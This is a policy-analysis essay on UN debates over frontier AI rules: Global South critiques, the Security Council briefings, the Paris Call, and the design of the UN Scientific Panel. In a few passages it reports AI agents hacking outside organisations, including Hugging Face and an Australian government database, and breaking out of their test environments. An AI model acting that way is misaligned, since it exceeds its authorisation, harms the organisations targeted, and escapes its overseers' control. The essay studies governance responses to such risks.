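Both of these groups reached the UN through submissions to the Dialogue. In the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), members asked the Dialogue to examine community control of data. Afterwards, the two coalitions and three others published a joint assessment with recommendations for future sessions, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). At least one of the scholars, Ricaurte, also has a direct route to the UN. Her biography lists her as a member of an expert group on implementing UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

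It is much harder to show that this scholarship changed what governments said. The coalitions name no scholar in their statement. According to APC, a member organisation, the Forum has separately called for an economic order based on "digital non-alignment". Mejias proposed a Non-Aligned Technology Movement in 2020, so he may have influenced the Forum, but both phrases recall the Non-Aligned Movement, which governments founded during the Cold War.

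Similar wording in state speeches is even weaker evidence. The Group of 77 had raised minerals, water use and the concentration of computing power by May, so it can't have taken those points from a statement published in July. The coalitions' earlier submissions could have influenced the Group, or the Group could have influenced the coalitions, and the resemblance alone doesn't show which.

More likely, they share a source. Raúl Prebisch, the Argentine economist who helped develop the idea of centre and periphery, was the first head of the UN trade conference where the Group of 77 began. Diplomats were using a version of dependency theory long before scholars applied it to AI. The coalitions also took the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate diplomacy. In 1992 governments agreed that all countries share responsibility for protecting the climate but that richer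 ones should take the lead.

### Where the scholars and governments part

Png recommended that developing countries act together through the Group of 77, but warned that governments and citizens often want different things. She gave the example of Kenya, where two human rights organisations went to court over a national digital identity system. Birhane feared the system would leave some minorities stateless, because they had long struggled to get the documents needed to enrol.

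Mohamed and colleagues listed Aadhaar, the identity system in India's digital public infrastructure, among digital human rights concerns, along with a predictive policing system in New Delhi. Ricaurte criticised the state more broadly, writing that governments in countries such as Mexico adopt technology companies' way of seeing the world and use it to control marginalised people. She called this internal colonisation.

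China and India claim sovereignty for the state, but Png pointed out that Indigenous peoples also claim control over their own data, sometimes against the state. The Global Digital Justice Forum agrees with China that companies should not replace governments as rule-makers, but its submission on the Global Digital Compact combined a legitimate role for governments with human rights limits and a strong role for civil society.

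Birhane called China's treatment of the Uighurs cruel and criticised surveillance cameras in Johannesburg. The coalitions name Chinese corporations alongside American ones, which the Group of 77 has not done in its statements on AI. Their moratorium would also cover remote biometric recognition, so it would restrict police forces in developing countries as well as companies in California.

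## The reply from supporters of frontier-risk rules

Many of the critics ask who has the right to define AI's dangers. Supporters of frontier-risk rules reply that some of these dangers would affect every country, no matter who defined them, and that poor countries would have the least protection. They made this case most prominently at the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026.

### The case at the Security Council

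France called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, presided. France argued that AI puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within more people's reach. Distance offers little protection against this, because someone who uses a model to write malicious software or alter a virus can be far from the country that trained the model, and so can the victims. That summer, AI agents built by American companies had broken into other organisations' computer systems, and one had accessed an Australian government database, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

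Yoshua Bengio told ambassadors that they faced a threat that none of them would choose and "none can contain alone" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). This is true of Kenya or Barbados, which can't regulate a laboratory in California. It is less true of the United States and China, which together host most frontier developers and could do a lot to contain the threat by agreeing with each other. But such an agreement would leave everyone else dependent on two governments, which many developing countries say they want to avoid.

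Poor countries would also find it harder to recover. Rich countries have laboratories to identify a new pathogen, engineers to rebuild a hacked network and the credit to pay for both. By the end of 2021, a year after rich countries began vaccinating against Covid-19, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued in November 2026 that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people.

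The Group of 77 concludes from the same shortage of skills that AI is first a development issue. Supporters of frontier-risk rules can argue from the shortage that poor countries have the most to gain from safer models. They don't have to show that Sierra Leone's health ministry should worry about rogue AI more than malaria. Frontier developers would bear most of the cost of the rules, and Sierra Leone would need to commit little more than some of its diplomats' time.

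Bengio criticised the companies, saying that they admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions", Stanciuc reported. He also rejected their claim that competition forces them to keep racing: "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He acknowledged that many people see the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. Besides licensing, he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

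Sam Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". According to Xinhua, he also said that companies shouldn't build a system without strong evidence that they can align it (make it pursue the goals people intend), monitor it and keep it safe. Applied strictly, that standard would stop some projects, but Altman didn't say who should judge the evidence.

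The fourth briefer, Clément Delangue, runs Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked. He wanted companies to publish full records of what their agents do, but warned against science-fiction imagery and said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He proposed more open-source AI, which also suits his business. He had therefore made part of the critics' case before China's ambassador attacked "digital hegemony" and Pakistan's foreign minister warned of gatekeeping.

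### Who backed the proposals of autumn 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had been calling colleagues abroad about AI for some days before the Council met. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported him saying that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal on frontier AI.

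The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes two requests that bear directly on the entrenchment charge. It calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and it asks governments to ensure that countries in every region have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, though it doesn't say who should pay. It asks UN members only to "explore" a body that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

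The 22 leaders at launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Five of the countries belong to the Group of 77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye, all outside the Group, also joined. China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Barbados are not on the launch list. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

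Kenya and South Africa are the most telling signatories, since Singapore and the two Gulf states are rich. Three days after the launch, South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told the General Assembly that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" for AI, as Jahangir and Hendrix reported. His government evidently saw no conflict between supporting frontier rules and wanting to help write them.

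Not every country that hadn't signed the appeal was an opponent. France convened the Council meeting but had not signed, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted. Pakistan hadn't signed either, despite its qualified sympathy for pacing frontier AI.

France produced its own text, the Paris Call, on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) instead gives totals of six countries and ten companies. Sierra Leone is the only poor country on the Dutch list, which does not include Kenya or South Africa.

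The signatories of the Paris Call promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, especially for cyber and biological misuse and loss of control. They also promised a public repository of testing tools and confidential channels for whistleblowers. The developers among them agreed to install mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. But they promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text was too weak.

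China's complaint about small circles fits the Paris Call better than the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. The nine governments and nine companies behind the Paris Call can't claim to speak for the world, and most of the earlier work they cite came from G7 or summit meetings that few developing countries had access to. However, their text would leave safety standards to "competent national authorities", so no country would have to accept another country's standards.

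António Guterres made the broadest proposal, on 23 November at a special AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He urged member states to agree on a global framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He also said there was no single model for all countries, and wanted each to be able to test whether a system works safely in local conditions.

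Guterres can propose a framework but can't make governments negotiate one. He also leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue it.

The Bridgetown summit did more than the Paris meeting to answer developing countries' complaints. Its host, Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. This initiative was probably the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, since Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded that appeal. Barbados was not among the appeal's first signatories, but the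 meeting it hosted combined frontier safety with the demand for access.

### The entrenchment charge, measure by measure

Whether a rule would protect the leaders in AI depends on its design. That criticism applies most to chip export controls and hardly at all to a limit on how capable anyone's AI may become.

| Measure | Whom it binds first | Cost to a latecomer | Term that would answer the charge |
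|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Buyers in countries the exporter distrusts, chiefly China | No legal supply of the best chips, however careful the buyer | Licences that depend on safeguards, not nationality |
| Compute thresholds | Developers with the largest training runs | None below the threshold, but full duties above it | Lighter reporting duties for small developers |
| Pre-deployment testing | Companies about to release a frontier model | Staff, delay and outside access, paid for from a smaller income | Public money for tests, and results that all countries accept |
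| Licensing | Anyone who wants to train or release a frontier model | The cost of testing, and the risk of refusal | Published criteria, a right of appeal and no exemption for existing developers |
| Agreed slowdowns | The leaders, if the limit is a ceiling; everyone, if it is a limit on growth | Little under a ceiling, but a permanent gap under a limit on growth | A ceiling, with freedom to develop below it |

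Supporters of frontier-risk rules could abandon chip controls and keep the rest of their programme. Neither the Finnish and Norwegian appeal nor the Paris Call asks for such controls. The best safety argument for some control of chips is that inspectors can count them, which makes other limits easier to verify. But a government could require buyers to report how they use large numbers of chips without banning sales to whole countries. Regional pools of computing power, like those proposed in Bridgetown, would help small states that have little of their own, but would not help China.

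**Compute thresholds** do not affect most latecomers. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so reaching the 2023 US order's threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the final training run alone would cost about $140 million. Even if the proposed UN fund reached $3 billion and was split equally among vulnerable countries, that cost would be more than four times each country's share. India, however, could reach the threshold in about eleven weeks if its 38,000 shared chips were all H100s and were used for nothing else.

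A fixed threshold becomes a greater burden on latecomers as chips get cheaper, because a company could cross it in 2030 with a model that is years behind the best. California partly addressed this in a 2025 law, SB 53, by reserving the heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Raising the threshold along with the frontier would help latecomers more, but a model that can help someone make a virus doesn't become safer because a rival has a better one. It therefore makes sense to excuse a small developer from some paperwork, but not from tests for the most dangerous abilities.

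Testing before release has a fixed cost, which takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a full set of tests cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on testing, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. Public evaluators could remove most of that difference by testing small developers' models for free, and a shared repository like the one in the Paris Call would lower the cost further. A company in Chennai that adapts an already tested model to Tamil shouldn't have to repeat every test unless its changes add dangerous abilities.

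Open-weight models are harder to accommodate. Since users can remove the safeguards, testers have to judge the model without them, so an open-weight model could fail where an equally capable closed one passes. This would hurt latecomers who build on free models and the Chinese companies that publish many of them. The Paris signatories acknowledged both the risk and the benefits of open-weight models but didn't say which should prevail. If a developer delayed only the publication of the parameters and offered the model through a monitored service in the meantime, its business would suffer less, but this wouldn't help a country that wants to run the model itself.

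The criticism that licensing favours existing developers would be fair if they were exempt, as the first nuclear powers were under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date. It would be much weaker if OpenAI had to apply on the same terms as everyone else and the licensing authority had to explain any refusal, although the companies with the most lawyers would probably still get their licences first.

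An agreed slowdown can do the opposite of what critics charge and help latecomers catch up. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a latecomer's scores 60. A ceiling of 100 would stop the leader and let the latecomer close the gap. A rule that everyone may improve by only five points a year would keep the gap at 40 indefinitely. Ishaq Dar's warning about pacing as gatekeeping therefore applies to the limit on growth but not to the ceiling.

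The ceiling would also have to cover models that companies use internally. If it applied only to public releases, a leading company could keep improving its private models, use them for its own research and end the slowdown further ahead. Verification would then require inspectors inside the companies, and neither the United States nor China has publicly offered the UN that access.

### The American government and the leading companies

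The American government opposes frontier-risk rules, though one would expect it to support them if they mainly protected American dominance. Klare reported that in 2025 Michael Kratsios told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to impose centralised control and global governance on AI. Kratsios held the same position in 2026. Countries with far smaller AI industries, such as Finland and Norway, have led the campaign for rules. This is good evidence against the simple version of the entrenchment charge, in which the leading state writes safety rules to hold other countries back.

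But the United States can pursue its advantage without safety rules. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington research organisation CSIS, the Trump administration wants to set standards in practice by spreading American technology. An executive order of July 2025 presented the worldwide use of American AI, standards and governance models as a way to maintain American dominance. A country that builds its public services on an American model will find it expensive to switch, whether or not anyone tests the model. The lack of international rules can therefore entrench the leader too, and the fair, open market that some critics compare frontier rules with doesn't exist.

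American officials also take AI dangers more seriously than Donald Trump's use of the word "hoax" suggests. The administration had already acted against foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, and in September it reached what the Center on International Cooperation called a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. It seems to reject shared authority more consistently than it denies the risks. For a developing country, a deal between Washington and Beijing is even more exclusive than the Paris Call.

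The companies' behaviour is easier to reconcile with the charge, since a company can benefit from rules its government opposes. The Paris Call partly supports critics who think Altman and Amodei want to write their own rules, because its wording is weakest on outside evaluation, which would take some control away from the companies.

Other details fit less well with a plan to keep challengers out. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, so the incumbents are not acting together. Several of the companies that did sign, including Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Hugging Face, are much smaller than the American leaders and would be odd members of such a plan. They may have signed because the promises were easy to keep. If so, the text does little to protect incumbents or improve safety.

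A company that feared catastrophe would ask for common limits, because stopping alone would let a rival take the lead. A company that wanted protection from competitors might ask for the same limits, but it would have little reason to support terms that help latecomers, such as free testing for small rivals or a ceiling that let them catch up. A company that mainly feared an accident could accept those terms.

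## Whether developing countries reject catastrophic risk or only its priority

The case for frontier-risk rules won't persuade a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, but it might persuade one that mainly wants a say and some help. One way to tell them apart is to check in each leader's speech whether the leader accepts that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and what the leader asks for. A leader might deny or belittle the danger, accept it but rank development first, accept limits in return for access and a voice, or ask for binding rules.

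### Nine countries in September 2026

Pakistan and Liberia spoke in the Security Council, and the Democratic Republic of Congo spoke both there and in the General Assembly. The other six countries spoke in the General Debate. Except for Nigeria's speech, the table relies on the passages that reporters quoted or summarised.

| Country | View of catastrophic harm | Request | Closest group |
|---|---|---|---|
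| Nigeria | Rejects "paranoia", but says people can use AI for war | Partners for its technology sector, no AI rules | Belittles the danger |
| Argentina | Not stated | No preemptive regulation | None of the four |
| Bangladesh | Not stated | Technology transfer, skills, affordable access | Development first, if it accepts the danger |
| DR Congo | Not stated | A capacity-building fund and a part in setting standards | Development first, if it accepts the danger |
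| South Africa | Not stated, but signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal | A stake in the rules and more value from its minerals | Limits with access and a voice |
| Barbados | Says AI will affect every state; later hosted a safety summit | Rules that every state can shape | Limits with access and a voice |
| Pakistan | Accepts it | Human limits on AI capabilities, decided at the UN | Limits with access and a voice |
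| Liberia | Accepts it | Collective defences, with neither too much regulation nor too little | Limits, conditions unclear |
| Türkiye | Not stated, but signed the same appeal | A UN convention | Binding rules |

Nigeria came closest to dismissing the risk. According to Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), Vice President Kashim Shettima followed his line about paranoia by comparing AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He then blamed the fear of AI more on politics than on the technology, saying that much of the anxiety "reflects the distrust we have allowed to grow among us".

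The knife comparison covers misuse but not loss of control, because a knife does nothing by itself, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments that summer. The comparison can also be used to argue for rules. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, had used a version with a chef and a robber in the Security Council a year earlier. He concluded that if AI did bring about humanity's downfall, it would probably be because countries had failed to agree on common norms, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine transcript of that debate.

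Other parts of Shettima's speech would support a case for frontier-risk rules. He said that no country can fully protect itself from dangers beyond its borders, and that terrorism and cyberattacks exploit the gaps between national responses. He also called the choice between development and climate action false, and repeated Nigeria's aim of net-zero emissions by 2060. Nigeria had also signed the Bletchley declaration. He may have chosen "paranoia" with investors in mind, since his next paragraph advertised Nigeria's broadband, research institutions and young entrepreneurs.

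Argentina doesn't fit any of the four groups. Jahangir and Hendrix reported President Javier Milei's objection that if governments controlled AI development, a few people could restrict what everyone else could make. This resembles Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping, but Milei's reasoning would apply to any gatekeeper, even one chosen by all 193 member states, so a bigger role for developing countries would not answer him. His objection is libertarian, and someone could share it while holding almost any view of the risk. He also promised tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. If that means a cap on damages, the victims of a rogue agent would bear some of the loss, and the company would have less reason to prevent the accident.

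Bangladesh and the DR Congo seem to rank development first, but showing this would require evidence that their leaders accept catastrophic risk and consider it less pressing. In the quoted passages, they mainly warn about falling further behind. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, didn't want the digital divide to become an AI divide, and the Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, said it "cannot become an intelligence divide". She also supported the UN's proposed capacity-building fund and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt, of which her country is the largest producer.

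Remarks by Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, are slightly better evidence of priorities because she made them at the Security Council's meeting on frontier risk. Dunya News reported her saying that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Yoshua Bengio had just warned the meeting about loss of control, and she chose to talk about dependence, but nothing in her reported remarks contradicts him.

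South Africa shows why a government's silence about catastrophic risk is weak evidence that it is unconcerned. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African role in making the rules and for more "beneficiation", which means processing minerals at home before exporting them. The AI passage that reporters quoted did not mention the danger, and on those remarks alone South Africa belongs with the DR Congo. But three days earlier it had supported the appeal to control frontier models. Other governments may also be more worried than they sound.

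Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued for a vote on the rules on the grounds that AI "will affect every State". That is also a reason to have rules at all, and Barbados later hosted a summit on AI safety.

Pakistan gave the clearest conditional support for limiting AI. Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar is best known for his warning about gatekeeping, but Geo News reported that he also wanted humans to keep control of how AI systems are built and to limit "the speed and nature of their future capabilities". This is close to what supporters of a slowdown want. He said everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about them could not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals". He asked for UN forums open to every country.

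His condition may be hard to meet, because the United States, which leads in frontier AI, rejects global AI governance. If Pakistan insisted on a process with every country, it could support limits in principle for years without having to accept any. But Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, has asked for at least one limit that would apply to itself. In November 2026 it told the Security Council that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay strictly under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

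Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said the Council couldn't wait for a total collapse before organising collective defences, The News International reported. He also warned against over-regulating and under-regulating AI, especially where it is connected to cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. He accepts that the danger is serious, but it's unclear which limits he would support on a commercial model.

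President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye asked for the strongest legal form, saying that a common framework for AI was "long overdue". But a binding convention may have little to do with frontier risk. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, for example, requires its parties to protect human rights but sets no limit on model capabilities. Türkiye's signature on the frontier appeal suggests that it wants more than such a convention. The signature is weaker evidence of what the Global South wants, since Türkiye belongs to NATO and is not in the Group of 77.

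### What developing countries told the Council in 2025

Apart from China, twelve developing countries spoke at the first sitting of the Security Council's debate on 24 September 2025: Algeria, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Fiji, Guyana, Kyrgyzstan, Morocco, Pakistan, Panama, Sierra Leone, Somalia and Yemen. Early in the meeting, Bengio had warned that AI might one day operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". None of the twelve discussed that possibility, even to dispute it, whereas the American speaker dismissed existential risk.

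The twelve countries talked mostly about autonomous weapons, disinformation, cyberattacks and terrorists. Some of these dangers could be catastrophic. Five of the countries (Cambodia, Guyana, Morocco, Pakistan and Sierra Leone) connected AI with nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction or their spread.

Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that the fighting with India that May was the first time one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and "dual-capable" cruise missiles against another, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. A dual-capable missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the country under attack may have minutes to guess which. Asif argued that AI further shortens the time for diplomacy. He was describing a route to nuclear war, so Pakistan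 had acknowledged one catastrophic risk from AI a year before Dar discussed the pace of frontier development.

Morocco suggested the strongest legal measure. Its representative said the Council could consider an approach like resolution 1540 for AI capabilities that might reach terrorists and other non-state groups. That resolution, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of such groups' hands. An AI version would be binding, whereas Finland and Norway's appeal only asks governments to explore a new institution. It would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, because states can't stop terrorists from downloading publicly available files. Morocco didn't address this problem.

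Panama asked for an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI, with independent audits. Its foreign minister said that private development "cannot continue to escape public scrutiny". Cambodia wanted a dedicated AI body under the Secretary-General. Ten of the twelve governments, all but Yemen and Bangladesh, asked for international rules, standards or norms. Many of these requests were about military AI, and "norms" can mean very little. Still, so many governments probably would not have asked for international rules if they thought all such rules protected the countries that lead in AI.

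Several African speakers used colonial history to argue for more regulation. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, recalled how earlier inventions had helped others enslave and kill Africans. He called for a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and companies holding "such immense power", and for an outright ban on using generative AI tools against civilians. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies, especially military and security ones, and asked for clear rules on military AI. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism" and wanted the Council to monitor emerging AI threats regularly.

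Nearly all the speakers also mentioned development or access, but none said development should come before safety. Attaf came closest. He noted that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and said the main priority should be investment in infrastructure and skills. But he included laws on digital governance in the same priority. A minister who thinks development should come first is also less likely to say so in a meeting about peace and security.

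### Whether views moved within a year

Pakistan is the most useful of the few countries that can help answer that question, because its ministers spoke in the same forum in both 2025 and 2026. Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* (2025) quotes Asif as saying that AI applications "without meaningful human control, should be prohibited" and that AI must not become a "technological monopoly". His speech dealt mainly with weapons. By 2026 Pakistan was raising more dangers, and Dar also discussed how quickly frontier systems should improve. He kept the complaint about monopoly, so Pakistan's objection to letting a few actors decide had hardly changed.

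Sierra Leone seems to have moved in the same direction. In November 2026 it joined the Paris Call, whose signatories want to test models for loss of control, a danger Kabba had not mentioned. Bangladesh appears to have moved the other way. In 2025 its envoy called AI's potential dangers "pernicious" and warned that online disinformation could spread fast in such a densely populated country and have serious consequences offline. A year later its prime minister talked about access, but Bangladesh had a new government by then, and he was addressing the General Assembly.

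Events probably explain much of the change. Between the two meetings, AI agents attacked real organisations, and the Council invited the heads of frontier AI companies to the second meeting. Ministers usually prepare remarks on the announced subject, so a government may have accepted the idea of loss of control without mentioning it in 2025, or mentioned it in 2026 without having thought about it much.

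### Public opinion

Surveys show that people in some developing regions worry about AI as much as people in rich ones. Researchers at Oxford analysed the 2019 World Risk Poll, in which 154,195 people in 142 countries were asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years. In Latin America, 49% expected mostly harm, compared with 47% in North America and 11% in East Asia. Most respondents had never used a chatbot, so their answers are weak evidence of attitudes to frontier models.

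In 2025 the Pew Research Center published a survey of about 28,000 adults in 24 countries outside the United States. About half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, roughly the same share as in a separate survey of Americans. In India the figure was about one in five. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans said they had heard a lot about AI, so some of the apparent optimism may be a first impression.

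Neither survey included questions about catastrophe, or about whether governments should put it ahead of jobs or health care. Brazilians who are concerned about AI might be thinking of fraud, and Indians who are excited about it might still support strict tests. But the two countries differ enough to cast doubt on any claim about what "the Global South" thinks of AI risk.

### How to get a better answer

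Few developing countries appear to dismiss catastrophic risk outright, and strict claims that development matters more are hard to find. Developing countries more often object to who makes the rules and who gets the benefits. Several also accept that AI poses serious dangers, and some want stronger international law than supporters of frontier-risk rules have proposed.

This reading is tentative because the sample is small. Jahangir and Hendrix chose eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers, presumably because their statements were interesting, and quoted a few lines from each. Even if the nine countries in the table were a random sample, finding one that belittled the danger would be consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 48%.

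Researchers could get a much better answer by coding all 128 speeches that mentioned AI in the 2026 General Debate. Two people would separately read each full text and record whether the speaker accepts, doubts or doesn't mention catastrophic harm. They would record misuse, war and loss of control separately, and count a speaker as ranking development first only if the speaker explicitly compares it with catastrophic risk. They could then check the results against signatures on the frontier appeal to see how often countries that didn't mention catastrophic harm had supported the appeal. If dozens of developing countries took positions like Nigeria's, denial of catastrophic risk would be much more common than it now appears.

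A vote would be better evidence because speeches are easy to make and often serve other purposes, such as attracting investors. A General Assembly draft might have one paragraph calling for a halt to the release of any frontier model that fails an agreed safety test, and another promising money for computing power and testing laboratories in poorer countries. The Assembly's rules allow a delegate to request separate votes on parts of a text. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary would probably oppose the first paragraph and support the second. A government like Pakistan's, if it means what it says, would support both, and might oppose the whole text if the money were removed. Even then, the resolution would only be a recommendation, and some governments would vote to please an ally. Ratifying a treaty with the same two paragraphs would be stronger evidence of what they believe.

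## Who sits on the UN's AI panel and who sets the agenda of its dialogue

Developing countries that accept limits on AI mostly want a say in writing them. So far they have won a place in the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, though neither body can make rules. Governments spent eight months of 2025 negotiating how the two bodies would work, and much of the argument was about how far governments should control the panel's scientists.

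### From a climate-style panel to a list of forty

The Group of 77 (G77) wanted the panel to resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which governments elect the leadership and approve the summaries. In February 2025 it asked for a plenary of government representatives, with independent experts in working groups below it. It also wanted the panel to be able to commission studies on gaps in knowledge, "particularly for developing countries". Its list of possible topics had five entries under opportunities and only one under risks, "Potential risks of emerging systems", which could include loss of control but hardly makes it a priority. A month later the G77 rejected any selection committee and said both the panel and the dialogue should keep their focus on sustainable development.

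Costa Rica and Spain, which ran the talks, first proposed a different design. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes their March text, in which twenty experts chosen by the Secretary-General would oversee the reports and forty elected advisers would contribute. The May text added a plenary of governments, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dated 4 June, no longer included the plenary.

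| Text (2025) | Who chooses the experts | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | The 20 experts set the research priorities |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A committee appoints 40 experts; governments elect half of the committee and the Secretary-General names the rest | A plenary of governments meets twice a year to discuss the panel's work |
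| Revision 2, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends 40 names and the Assembly appoints them | No plenary; candidates "encouraged" to disclose conflicts of interest |
| Revision 3, 24 June | The same | Disclosure compulsory; no more than two members per nationality; no UN staff; balanced geography; no military AI |
| Revision 4, 17 July | The same, but without a clause on governments' nominations | The limit of two applies to employers instead of nationalities |
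| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | The same, with "due consideration" for governments' nominations | The limit of two applies to both |

Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, wrote in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they argued for a "tenuous link" between governments and the panel and for more say over nominations, while the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The plenary that the developing countries requested in February would have been a stronger link than "tenuous" suggests. Iran said that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*.

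Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported that the G77 and China could not support the June draft. They probably got the clause on governments' nominations restored in the final text, since the G77 listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among its priorities on the day of adoption. They did not get the plenary or the power to commission studies. Losing the plenary may have helped them, because the United States could have held up every report if governments had to approve summaries by consensus, as they do in the IPCC.

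Oweke wrote that governments on all sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies. Members of the Global Digital Justice Forum had asked to exclude industry-backed people altogether, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. The final rule, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is weaker. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but company employees can still serve.

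It is harder to say who proposed the nationality limit or the exclusion of military AI, because governments negotiated behind closed doors. The military exclusion may have been routine, since the American and Chinese AI resolutions of 2024 both had one. Global Partners Digital feared the exclusion would also cover systems with both civilian and military uses. That hasn't happened so far, as the panel's first report discusses AI-aided cyberattacks and the possibility of private groups using AI to make biological weapons.

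Negotiators scaled back the Dialogue's planned outcome. The May draft provided for a declaration on AI governance that the Assembly would adopt. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas". The President of the Assembly appoints the two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and they choose the main topics.

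The Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote, though the United States forced one that same morning on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### The forty members and the vote

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's forty seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. António Guterres called his list of 19 women and 21 men geographically diverse and gender-balanced.

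Fifteen of the panel's members come from the UN regional group that covers Western Europe and countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia. Another 10 come from Asia and the Pacific, 8 from Africa, 4 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 from Eastern Europe. The countries that the Group of 77 lists as members, including China, have 19 seats, just under half of the total, although they make up about two thirds of the Assembly.

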